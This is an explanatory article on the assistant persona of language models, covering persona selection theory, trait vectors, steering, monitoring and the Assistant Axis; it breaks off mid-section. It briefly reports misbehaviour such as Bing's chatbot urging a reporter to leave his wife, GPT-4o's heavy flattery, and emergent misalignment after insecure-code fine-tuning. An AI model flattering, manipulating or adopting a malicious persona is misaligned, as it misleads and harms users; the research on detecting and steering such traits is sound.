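# Interpreting and steering the assistant persona of language models

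## The assistant persona and how it appears inside a model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Whatever the user asks, the chatbot normally answers as the same character, a polite, well-informed helper that follows instructions, turns down some requests and describes itself as an AI. Researchers call this character the assistant persona. They have found patterns in the network's internal activity that track the persona and its traits, which they use to detect when a model departs from the persona, and to change the persona or keep it stable.

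Developers have practical reasons to care about the assistant persona. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter in 2023 that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* points out that the company's own tests had missed the problem.

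### From many speakers to one

Training starts with pre-training, which adjusts the network's parameters to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. Predicting well requires some information about who is writing. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. It has to do the same for the speakers in a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. The resulting base model can continue text by a wide range of speakers and has no default voice.

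Researchers in this area use the word *persona* loosely, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers format conversations as a script with two parts, a user and an assistant, and adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's lines become more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. A script can produce some of this behaviour without post-training. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, got passable assistant behaviour by showing a model fourteen sample conversations and letting it continue. Post-training makes the assistant the model's default persona,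 though perhaps not a very firm one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training moves a model toward the assistant persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

### The persona selection model and a rival

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turned this picture into an explicit theory. On their account pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the assistant might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each post-training example, a prompt *x* with a reply *y*, then acts as evidence. Personas that would have answered *x* with *y* gain weight, and the others lose it. If one reads this as ordinary Bayesian updating, the rule is

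$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(\text{persona}) \times \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{persona}).$$

The outcome is still a distribution over versions of the assistant, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which one appears. Under the persona selection model, one can predict what the system will do by asking what that assistant would do. This view allows for new skills learned in post-training and for an assistant whose character varies across contexts. Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian reading is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

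The theory explains why a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so each training example makes the model more likely to adopt a malicious persona. If the prompt openly asks for insecure code, the same reply is not evidence of malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear.

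Most of these results came before the theory, so they support it less than they seem to. Later work gives it stronger support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, some of whom had quirks such as talking about crows when a trigger appears, and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion is as easy to read from the internal activity of base models as from that of their post-trained versions, which suggests that post-training reuses existing representations. Marks and colleagues caution that representations left over from pre-training may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would keep finding them whatever else post-training had built.

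The rival view is that people specified little about the assistant and left models to fill in details. Its best-known statement is *the void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The first public specification amounted to three adjectives, "helpful, honest, and harmless", and the training text at that time contained no record of such an AI, a point that *Jan's Shortform* stresses in its summary of the essay. In a comment under it, nostalgebraist wrote that most of the assistant's noticeable qualities were either chosen by people, perhaps thoughtlessly, or arose as models filled in unspecified details. Text about chatbots later entered the training data and supplied more of them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) restates the view, describing the assistant as an underspecified fictional character patched together from disparate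 patterns.

Both accounts treat the assistant as a character that the model simulates, and Marks and colleagues name nostalgebraist among their forerunners. The accounts differ over how fully formed that character was before post-training selected it. What we know about people should be a decent guide to how the assistant behaves in new situations if post-training selects a rich, coherent persona. If the persona is incomplete, behaviour in those situations depends on whatever text fills the gaps, and we should expect inconsistency. The loose tether that Lu and colleagues describe fits either account. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports that assistants seem to be growing less coherent as models improve, though this is only an impression.

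Neither account establishes that the persona explains everything a model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from the view that the network is an alien agent wearing the assistant as a mask to the view that it is a neutral simulator that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the *user* offers a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across fifty variants of the test, its base model typically gave about even odds. Post-training evidently affected the user's lines as well as the assistant's, but the result does not show whether this comes from a second agent or from the assistant's own preferences.

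Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, is the other source of doubt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* calls the assistant a recombination of existing personas "to a first approximation", but concedes that this is less likely to hold for training on tasks with checkable answers. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of both current and future systems. Marks and colleagues agree that much heavier post-training could weaken their theory. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that too is an informal judgement.

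### Activations, directions and projections

Looking for a persona inside a model requires knowing how the model processes text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. This running vector, one per token, is called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes while processing text are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

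A direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to represent a trait, role or concept. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

Real residual streams hold thousands of numbers per token, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the direction for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, is **v** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. At some token the activation is **h** = (2, 1, 5). Its projection is

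$$\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 2(0.6) + 1(0.8) + 5(0) = 2.0.$$

At a token in a more flattering reply, the activation might be (4, 3, 5), with a projection of 4.8. Comparing such projections is called monitoring. Steering means changing the activation. Adding 3**v** to **h** gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), and the projection rises from 2.0 to 5.0, by exactly the steering strength of 3. The third number stays at 5 because **v** has no component there. Later layers compute with the altered vector, so the effects can spread well beyond the trait the researcher intended to change.

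All this assumes that traits correspond to directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version in which every concept present has its own vector and the activation is the sum of these vectors, **h** = **c**₁ + **c**₂ + … + **c**ₙ. If the concept vectors hardly overlap, projecting the activation onto one of them shows roughly how much of that concept is present.

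The linear representation hypothesis is contested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that models represent *all* features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent *some* features that way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for today's language models; some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases and is almost impossible to refute, because finding one feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't show that no others are.

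Much also depends on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. A linear classifier applied to the model's activations identified whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers asked instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. A trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic" is much vaguer than a piece on a board, and success with one trait, in one model and at one layer, does not guarantee success elsewhere. Lee and colleagues find that many papers assume linearity to justify their tools.

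### Four ways to shape a persona

Prompting requires the least access. Anyone with a chat window can tell a model to write as a burnt-out employee, and a business that builds on the model can add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. According to Lambert, prompting gets "shockingly far" but is not stable.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters, so it requires a way to read and overwrite those activations. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, whose parameters anyone can download. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, normally only the company has this access.

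Fine-tuning continues training on new examples and changes the model's parameters. It requires suitable examples, computing power, and either the weights or a service through which the developer trains the model on a customer's data. The change carries over into every later conversation, along with any unwanted side effects, such as those seen with the insecure code.

Character training is fine-tuning with the persona itself as the target. Anthropic added it to its training with Claude 3 in 2024. In the version Anthropic has described, researchers write down a trait, and the model generates user messages relevant to it, drafts replies and ranks them by how well they show the trait. Character training requires the same access to a model as other fine-tuning, but the know-how has mostly stayed inside the leading companies. Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger published the first open version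 in 2025. They then used prompts to try to push models out of character. Personas set by system prompt broke easily, steering gave inconsistent results across models, and fine-tuned characters kept expressing their traits. This account of the comparison comes from Lambert, who co-wrote the work.

### Correlation, cause and control

Suppose a team finds a direction for sycophancy. It may claim that the projection onto this direction is higher when the model flatters, which is a correlation. It may claim that the direction causes flattery, so that adding it increases flattery and subtracting it reduces flattery. Or it may claim that developers can safely use the direction to control flattery in a product. Each claim needs its own evidence, but papers on personas easily treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

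*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) shows that a direction can reliably separate two concepts inside a model and still have little or no effect on the model's behavior. The study tested a pattern seen in human gamblers, whose appetite for risk depends on whether a gain or loss is still on paper or already settled. From 756 pairs of prompts, the researchers computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, that separates "settled" from "on paper", and it also worked on new prompts. Bets rose by about 84 Swiss francs for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's projection onto this direction. That difference shrank to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the prompt's subject, the sums involved and similar features. When the researchers steered the model along the direction, the median change in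 the bet over 648 prompts was zero at every strength, and the average rose slightly whether they pushed toward "settled" or toward "on paper". The model is small and the concept is not a persona trait, so the results don't establish anything about sycophancy in particular.

Other directions pass the causal test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction for a language such as French reliably changes the language a model answers in, across several model families. Removing the direction did not completely erase the model's language identity, so it is not the only cause of the behaviour.

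To control a model safely, a developer has to cause the intended change without disrupting the rest of the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a causal effect that did not provide this control. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and studied a probe, a linear classifier that reads truth from the activations. They broke the probe into parts called latents using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Of the 100 latents that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Deleting latents from this shared group flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted, compared with about 6% for latents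 that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

The shared latents affect the model's answers. In a sample of 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", regardless of whether the statements were true. The model's accuracy was 40% before the deletion and did not rise afterward.

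## Finding the direction for a single trait

The arithmetic above used a made-up direction for sycophancy. To find a real one, researchers get a model to answer the same questions in two opposed ways and compare its activations. The standard version comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), who call the result a *persona vector*. *Trait vector* is a clearer name, since each vector represents one trait, and a persona has many.

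### From a description to a vector

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, restate the procedure of Chen and colleagues. For sycophancy it goes like this:

1. Describe the trait in a sentence, for instance "agrees with the user whether or not the user is right", and write a rubric for scoring it.
2. Write opposed system prompts in several phrasings, usually five. One side tells the model to flatter and agree, the other to be frank.
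3. Ask the model neutral questions under both kinds of prompt. The questions leave room for flattery without mentioning it. Twenty questions and five phrasings give 100 combinations.
4. Have an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Keep the answers that do what their prompt asked and still make sense, with the cut-off at 50.
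5. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the kept answers. Average over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers on each side.
6. Subtract the frank average from the sycophantic one: $\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$.

Suppose the sycophantic answers average (3, 1, 2) and the frank ones (1, 1, 0). The difference is (2, 0, 2), and dividing it by its length of about 2.83 gives the unit vector (0.707, 0, 0.707). A new activation of (2, 5, 1) then has the projection

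$$2(0.707) + 5(0) + 1(0.707) \approx 2.12.$$

The 5 adds nothing to the projection, because the two sets of answers did not differ in that coordinate. The projection of 2.12 needs to be compared with those of the two averages. The sycophantic average projects to 3.54 and the frank average to 0.71, so the new activation lies halfway between them.

Subtraction removes what the two sets of answers share, such as the subject of the questions and the chat format. The result reflects every difference between them, and sycophancy may not be the only one.

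Language models now write most of the prompts and questions used to find a trait's direction. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote five prompt pairs and 40 questions per trait, Qwen 3.5 9B answered every combination twice, and GPT 5 Mini scored the 800 answers. Lu and colleagues ran a similar pipeline for 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic". The choice of model for writing the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) compared several, and prompts from small open models still produced effective vectors for Llama-3-8B.

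### Judge, sample size, layer and tokens

The judge is needed because models do not always follow the prompt. A model told to be malicious may refuse, and including refusals in the "malicious" average would pull the vector toward refusal. Research groups use different thresholds. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, kept a pair of answers if one scored at least 50 for the trait and the other scored below 50, so a pair at 51 and 49 would count. Lu and colleagues required a gap of at least 50 points, which rules out such near-ties. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) generated 2,400 answers per trait and used the unfiltered set when fewer than five passed the filter on either side. This happened only for "evil", one of the traits safety researchers most want to track, so the vector for that trait came from unfiltered answers.

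Sample sizes vary widely, from the 100 combinations in Chen and colleagues' procedure to the 2,400 answers per trait in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. More data averages out quirks of wording in individual answers, but it doesn't remove an unintended difference that all the pairs share. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap between the two sets of activations and how well the vector steered.

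The procedure gives a separate vector at every layer, and most researchers pick one in the middle or somewhat later. *Persona Matters* (2026) used a layer at about half the model's depth for all its traits, while Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28. Researchers can also test the layers to choose one. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested which layer was best for reading traits. It generated system prompts with a specified level of each trait, then used regression to find the layer where the projections best tracked that level. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested the layers for steering. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding a vector for unsafe advice produced the most unsafe answers at a middle layer and far fewer at early or late layers. Walsh and Barkett found that an easily read direction may not steer anything, so the test ought to match the intended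 use.

Researchers must also choose which tokens to read activations from. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracted vectors at the last token of the prompt, at the first token of the answer, and as an average over the whole answer. The average is the usual choice for traits, but it hides large differences between tokens. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how far a prompt asking for sycophancy shifted the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at each token of its answers. The shift was large at some tokens and very small at others.

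### Where the useful signal is

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, measured how much the choice of text and tokens matters. They kept the intervention the same throughout, adding a vector to the activations during generation, and varied only where the vector came from. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their 20 targets comprised eleven things to mention (coffee, cats), seven manners of answering (angry, flattering, heavy on emoji), refusal of every request, and readable nonsense. Sixteen source prompts per target supplied the activations. The steered model then answered unrelated questions, and an answer succeeded if a judge model found that it showed the target and remained readable. The average success rates across the three models were:

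| Text the activations came from | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

A vector taken from an answer full of emoji, without the instruction that prompted it, was weak even though the answer clearly showed the target trait. The last token before the answer gave the strongest vector. Ye and colleagues infer that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do more than what it has already written. They checked this on 16 tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word. To answer "big" with "small", the model has to work out the answer before writing it, and nothing remains to be worked out afterwards. On these tasks, vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it.

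This result is less relevant to trait vectors than it looks in the table. The contrastive procedure averages over the answer's tokens, but the system prompt still precedes them, so the closest entry in the table is the 42.6% one, not the 19.8% one. The table also pools several ways of building a vector. Ye and colleagues break the results down by method only for Gemma. On the seven manners of answering, the plain difference of means succeeded 96.9% of the time with an average over prompt and answer, and 93.4% with the last token of the prompt. With the prompt removed, averaging over the answer succeeded 67.0% of the time. For a trait vector, at least on Gemma, keeping the instruction in the context matters more than the choice of tokens.

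All these scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, which inflates them. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the last prompt token still beat the answer-only average by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. The judge agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 sampled outputs. Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues, using a small set of traits, reached a different conclusion about source text.

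They also found a better baseline to subtract. A state read just before the answer reflects the question and any half-finished sentence as well as the target, so they subtracted the model's state on a prompt with the same ending but nothing earlier that points to the target. For vectors built from averages, this raised success on all three models compared with the ordinary contrast with opposed or neutral examples, from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma, from 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen and from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama.

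### Altruism and forgiveness in strategic games

Sun and Zhang used games with money at stake to compare a model's words with its choices. They first built a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas, each answered under five altruistic and five selfish instructions. The model then played six games. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Apology Game, it has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. For each answer, Sun and Zhang recorded an altruism rating from GPT-4.1-mini, the projection onto the vector, and the decision.

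Altruistic instructions in the prompt raised both the ratings and the projections, and the model gave more. Selfish instructions produced about the same ratings and projections as no instruction. The model may already play selfishly by default, or selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model. The second explanation has some support, because steering strongly against the altruism vector increased the offers in two of the games.

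Steering toward altruism raised average giving in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55, at a steering strength of 3. In the Apology Game, though, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the offer by only half.

In one version of the Trust Game, the model decides how much to invest with a partner who returned nothing last time. Steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's ratings of the model's words but made its choices less forgiving. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step.

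The reason may be how Sun and Zhang built the vector. They instructed the model to "encourage" reconciliation, "advocate" second chances and "frame" past wrongs as chances for growth, and the judge picked the answers that sounded most forgiving. A vector made from such answers may well capture forgiving talk. GPT-4.1-mini also rated the outcomes, a circularity that Sun and Zhang acknowledge, and they tested only one small model.

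### When a vector picks up something else

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in four models. They built risk-taking vectors in nine ways and tested them on questionnaires and two gambling tasks, where the model decides how many cards to flip or how far to pump up a balloon. A vector passed a test only if its effect clearly exceeded those of random directions. Vectors built from personality descriptions, including one based on the recipe of Chen and colleagues, passed 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but none of 40 gambling tests. Vectors built from the model's own earlier gambles passed all 16 of their gambling tests but hardly changed its questionnaire answers. Only vectors built from task instructions seemed to affect both questionnaire answers and gambling behavior.

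Much of that reach came from wording. Following the instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" means choosing a large number as well as taking a risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts and removed them from the vectors, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on gambling (95% confidence interval: 18% to 47%).

In the worked example, suppose the third number tracks a chatty style unrelated to flattery. The vector (2, 0, 2) then contains as much chattiness as sycophancy, and a frank but chatty answer at (1, 1, 3) projects to 2.83, close to the sycophantic average of 3.54. Removing the style direction (0, 0, 1) from the vector leaves (2, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) at unit length. The chatty answer now projects to 1, the same as the average frank answer.

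Better prompts can prevent some of this. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend about the same quarter, so the two differ in medium as well as formality. A vector that tracks formality itself should also work on new topics and in new genres, and the study's held-out prompts cover both. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) addressed the problem in the pairs themselves, matching the two sentences in each of its 200 pairs per trait for length, topic and syntax.

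In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B write an answer under a neutral prompt, then fed that answer back to the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described a careful writer. Because the answer was identical both times, its wording could not explain a difference in activations. Nadaf built contrasts for style and topic in the same way, summarised each contrast as a set of eight directions, and measured the overlaps on a scale from 0 to 1. Persona overlapped with style at 0.182 and with topic at 0.097, where chance would give about 0.002. Reckless writers do have a somewhat different style, but about 82% of the persona pattern lies outside the style pattern. However, the two system prompts still differ in content and length, other style prompts might have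 overlapped more, and the measurement comes from a single model.

A vector can also represent the trait in someone other than the model. Sun and Zhang made a second altruism vector from instructions about how generous *other* people are, and it shifted the model's predictions about the other player more than the first vector did. To separate the model's traits from the user's, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* builds one vector from prompts that give the model the trait and another from prompts that give it to the user, then subtracts the user vector from the model vector.

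Removing every overlap between directions would be a mistake. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out, so the directions for toxicity and negative sentiment may overlap for good reason. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made the directions for five personality traits perpendicular, steering became much less effective. The study eventually separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular).

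A trait has no single correct vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited "evil" through character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three resulting vectors raised evil ratings by about 10 to 13 points on average, but each way of eliciting the trait brought out different facets of it.

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, combine several checks on vectors for occupational roles, and the same checks would work for traits. The models answered the same questions in every role, so the roles' vectors could not differ merely because the questions did. The researchers repeated each extraction 30 times, compared vectors from questions inside and outside a role's field, and steered with random vectors of equal size as a control. At ordinary sampling randomness, repeated extractions had average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.98 with one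 another, and the vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B passed all the checks on activations. But steering with them raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points on Qwen and at most 7.0 on Llama.

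## Mapping many roles and locating the assistant among them

A vector for a single trait does not show where the assistant persona as a whole lies relative to the other characters a model can play. To find out, Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play hundreds of characters. They computed an average activation for each character and studied how the averages differ.

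### Building the map

The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle, ghost and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. The team prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. It also answered them as itself, under four system prompts that told it to respond normally and once with no system prompt, giving another 1,200 answers.

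GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the answers by how far the role-playing model had taken on its role. An answer counted as "fully" in role if the model never mentioned being an AI, and as "partly" in role if it still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded answers that ignored the role. For each role, they averaged the model's middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the "fully" answers, and separately over those of the "partly" answers, wherever there were at least ten answers of that kind. Each average is a role vector, so a role such as "robot" could produce two. Llama ended up with 377 vectors, Gemma with 448 and Qwen with 463.

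A role vector still contains everything that all the answers have in common, because nobody has subtracted an opposite from it. Lu and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean of all the role vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$, from each one and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors differ most:

$$\mathbf{u}_1 = \underset{\|\mathbf{u}\|=1}{\arg\max} \; \sum_i \big((\mathbf{r}_i - \bar{\mathbf{r}})\cdot \mathbf{u}\big)^2.$$

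The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Suppose there are only four roles and, after the subtraction, the reviewer sits at (3, 1), the analyst at (3, −1), the bard at (−3, 1) and the ghost at (−3, −1). The squared lengths add to 40, of which 36 come from the first number and 4 from the second. The first component is then (1, 0), which explains 90% of the variance and separates the reviewer and the analyst from the bard and the ghost.

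### What separates one role from another

Real role vectors have thousands of numbers, but relatively few components describe most of the differences among them. Four components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, while Qwen needs 8 and Llama needs 19. In ordinary conversation, the same components explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, as measured on 18,777 assistant answers to prompts from a chat dataset. The rest probably reflects the subject and syntax of the answers.

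Because activations from different models cannot be compared number by number, Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role vector aligned with a component, then correlated those values between models. The correlation for the first component was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie toward one end of this component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other.

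The models' components are less similar after the first. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs roughly from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers, and the two models' versions correlate at 0.89. Gemma's second component separates informal roles from systematic ones, and correlates with the others at less than 0.61. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's is almost unrelated to either. The researchers named these later components by reading lists of roles, and they acknowledge that confirming the names would require steering experiments.

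The components were computed without the default assistant's vector, so its position on them is a real finding. If the two most extreme roles on each component are placed at 0 and 1, the assistant is only 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine in the top ten. The generalist is among the roles closest to the assistant in all three models. The closest traits vary more: calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama.

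The sorting of the answers may have strengthened the first component. The "partly" vectors come from answers in which the model calls itself an AI, so they probably lie nearer the assistant than the "fully" vectors do. Some of the spread could therefore come from how deeply the model entered a role rather than which role it was. But Lu and colleagues got a similar result from a map of their 240 trait vectors, which didn't involve this sorting. Its first component runs from traits like conscientious, methodical and calm to traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter, with correlations above 0.81 between models.

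### The Assistant Axis

Having seen the assistant at the end of the main component, Lu and colleagues defined a direction that points to it by construction. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the *n* role vectors from fully in-role answers:

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{r}_i.$$

They computed the axis separately at every layer. In the four-role example, the average role is (0, 0), so an assistant at (4, 3) would give the axis (4, 3), whose cosine similarity with the first component is 0.8. In the real models, the similarity was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle one. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0, so this is a strong match, but at 0.71 about half of the axis's squared length still lies outside the first component.

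Lu and colleagues recommend this contrast vector over the first principal component for anyone reproducing the work in another model, although the two performed about equally well in their experiments. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most, which may not be likeness to the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, the default assistant did not sit at either end, and steering along the component gave ambiguous results. However, the subtraction used to compute the contrast vector always returns some direction, even in a model where the assistant is not distinctive, so steering is needed to test whether that direction matters.

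The axis also depends on the list of roles, which Lu and colleagues consider incomplete. They suspect their prompts missed some dimensions of persona. The exact selection from the list seems to matter little. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rebuilt Qwen's English axis from a reduced set of roles and questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, though axes built in other languages matched the English one less well. The reduced set came from the same list, so this result doesn't show what a quite different list would produce.

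### Steering away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher, lawyer and debugger. A model usually accepts such a role while still identifying itself as an AI. They gave each role four system prompts and five questions like "Who are you?", and steered the model along the axis at a middle layer while it answered. DeepSeek-V3 judged who seemed to be speaking in each answer.

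All three models gave up the assistant's identity more often when steered away from the assistant. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen if unsteered. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience, and with more steering, it said it was C-17, a coder who prays to a god of code. Llama was the most likely to take on a new identity, human about as often as nonhuman. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, while Qwen tended to invent human lives, including birthplaces.

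Strong steering produced a mystical, theatrical voice, most clearly in Gemma and Llama. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is what an average of many role-played characters sounds like. If so, the voice may partly reflect the choice of roles, which included oracles, ghosts and leviathans. Steering Qwen along the first component instead of the axis produced invented human lives more often and the mystical voice less often.

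Pushing the models toward the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign them a villainous persona. This result led the researchers to activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection onto the axis falls too low. The two experiments are good evidence that the axis influences which character the model plays, at least in these models. All three are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token, and none was a frontier model. Only Qwen has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, and the researchers switched it off. Many current assistants differ on all of these points, so the axis may not look the same in them.

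### The axis before post-training

The axis could come from post-training, or it could reflect distinctions the model had already learned from its pre-training text. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they ran the answers that the post-trained Gemma wrote in its various roles through the base model and rebuilt the map. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the default assistant's answers again fell at one end of the first component. Anthropic, which supported the research through its fellowship programme, says in its summary that the axes of base and post-trained models "looked very similar", but the paper describes this test only for Gemma. The test shows that the base model could distinguish the characters in text another model had written, but not that it would produce an assistant on its own.

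In the second test, Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Because base models do not take turns in a conversation, the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and generated 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. When they steered toward the assistant, more of the speakers were therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

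Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that associations such as being an AI are added later. The persona selection model would predict this. But it doesn't rule out the rival view, because a model filling in the details of an underspecified assistant could also plausibly draw on therapists and consultants.

Work on single traits supports the same conclusion. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait vectors from a base model still steer its post-trained versions, even though each stage of post-training changes how strongly the model expresses the traits. They argue that the assistant is closer to a particular configuration of traits formed in pre-training than to a new representation. They tested four traits and two model families, and in one family, Apertus, early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect on the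 post-trained model.

### Whether role-play replaces the assistant

On Lu and colleagues' map, a model playing a ghost is far from the assistant. The map could look the same whether role-play replaces the assistant or adds a character on top of it, because the axis is a difference between averages and anything the assistant and the roles share cancels out.

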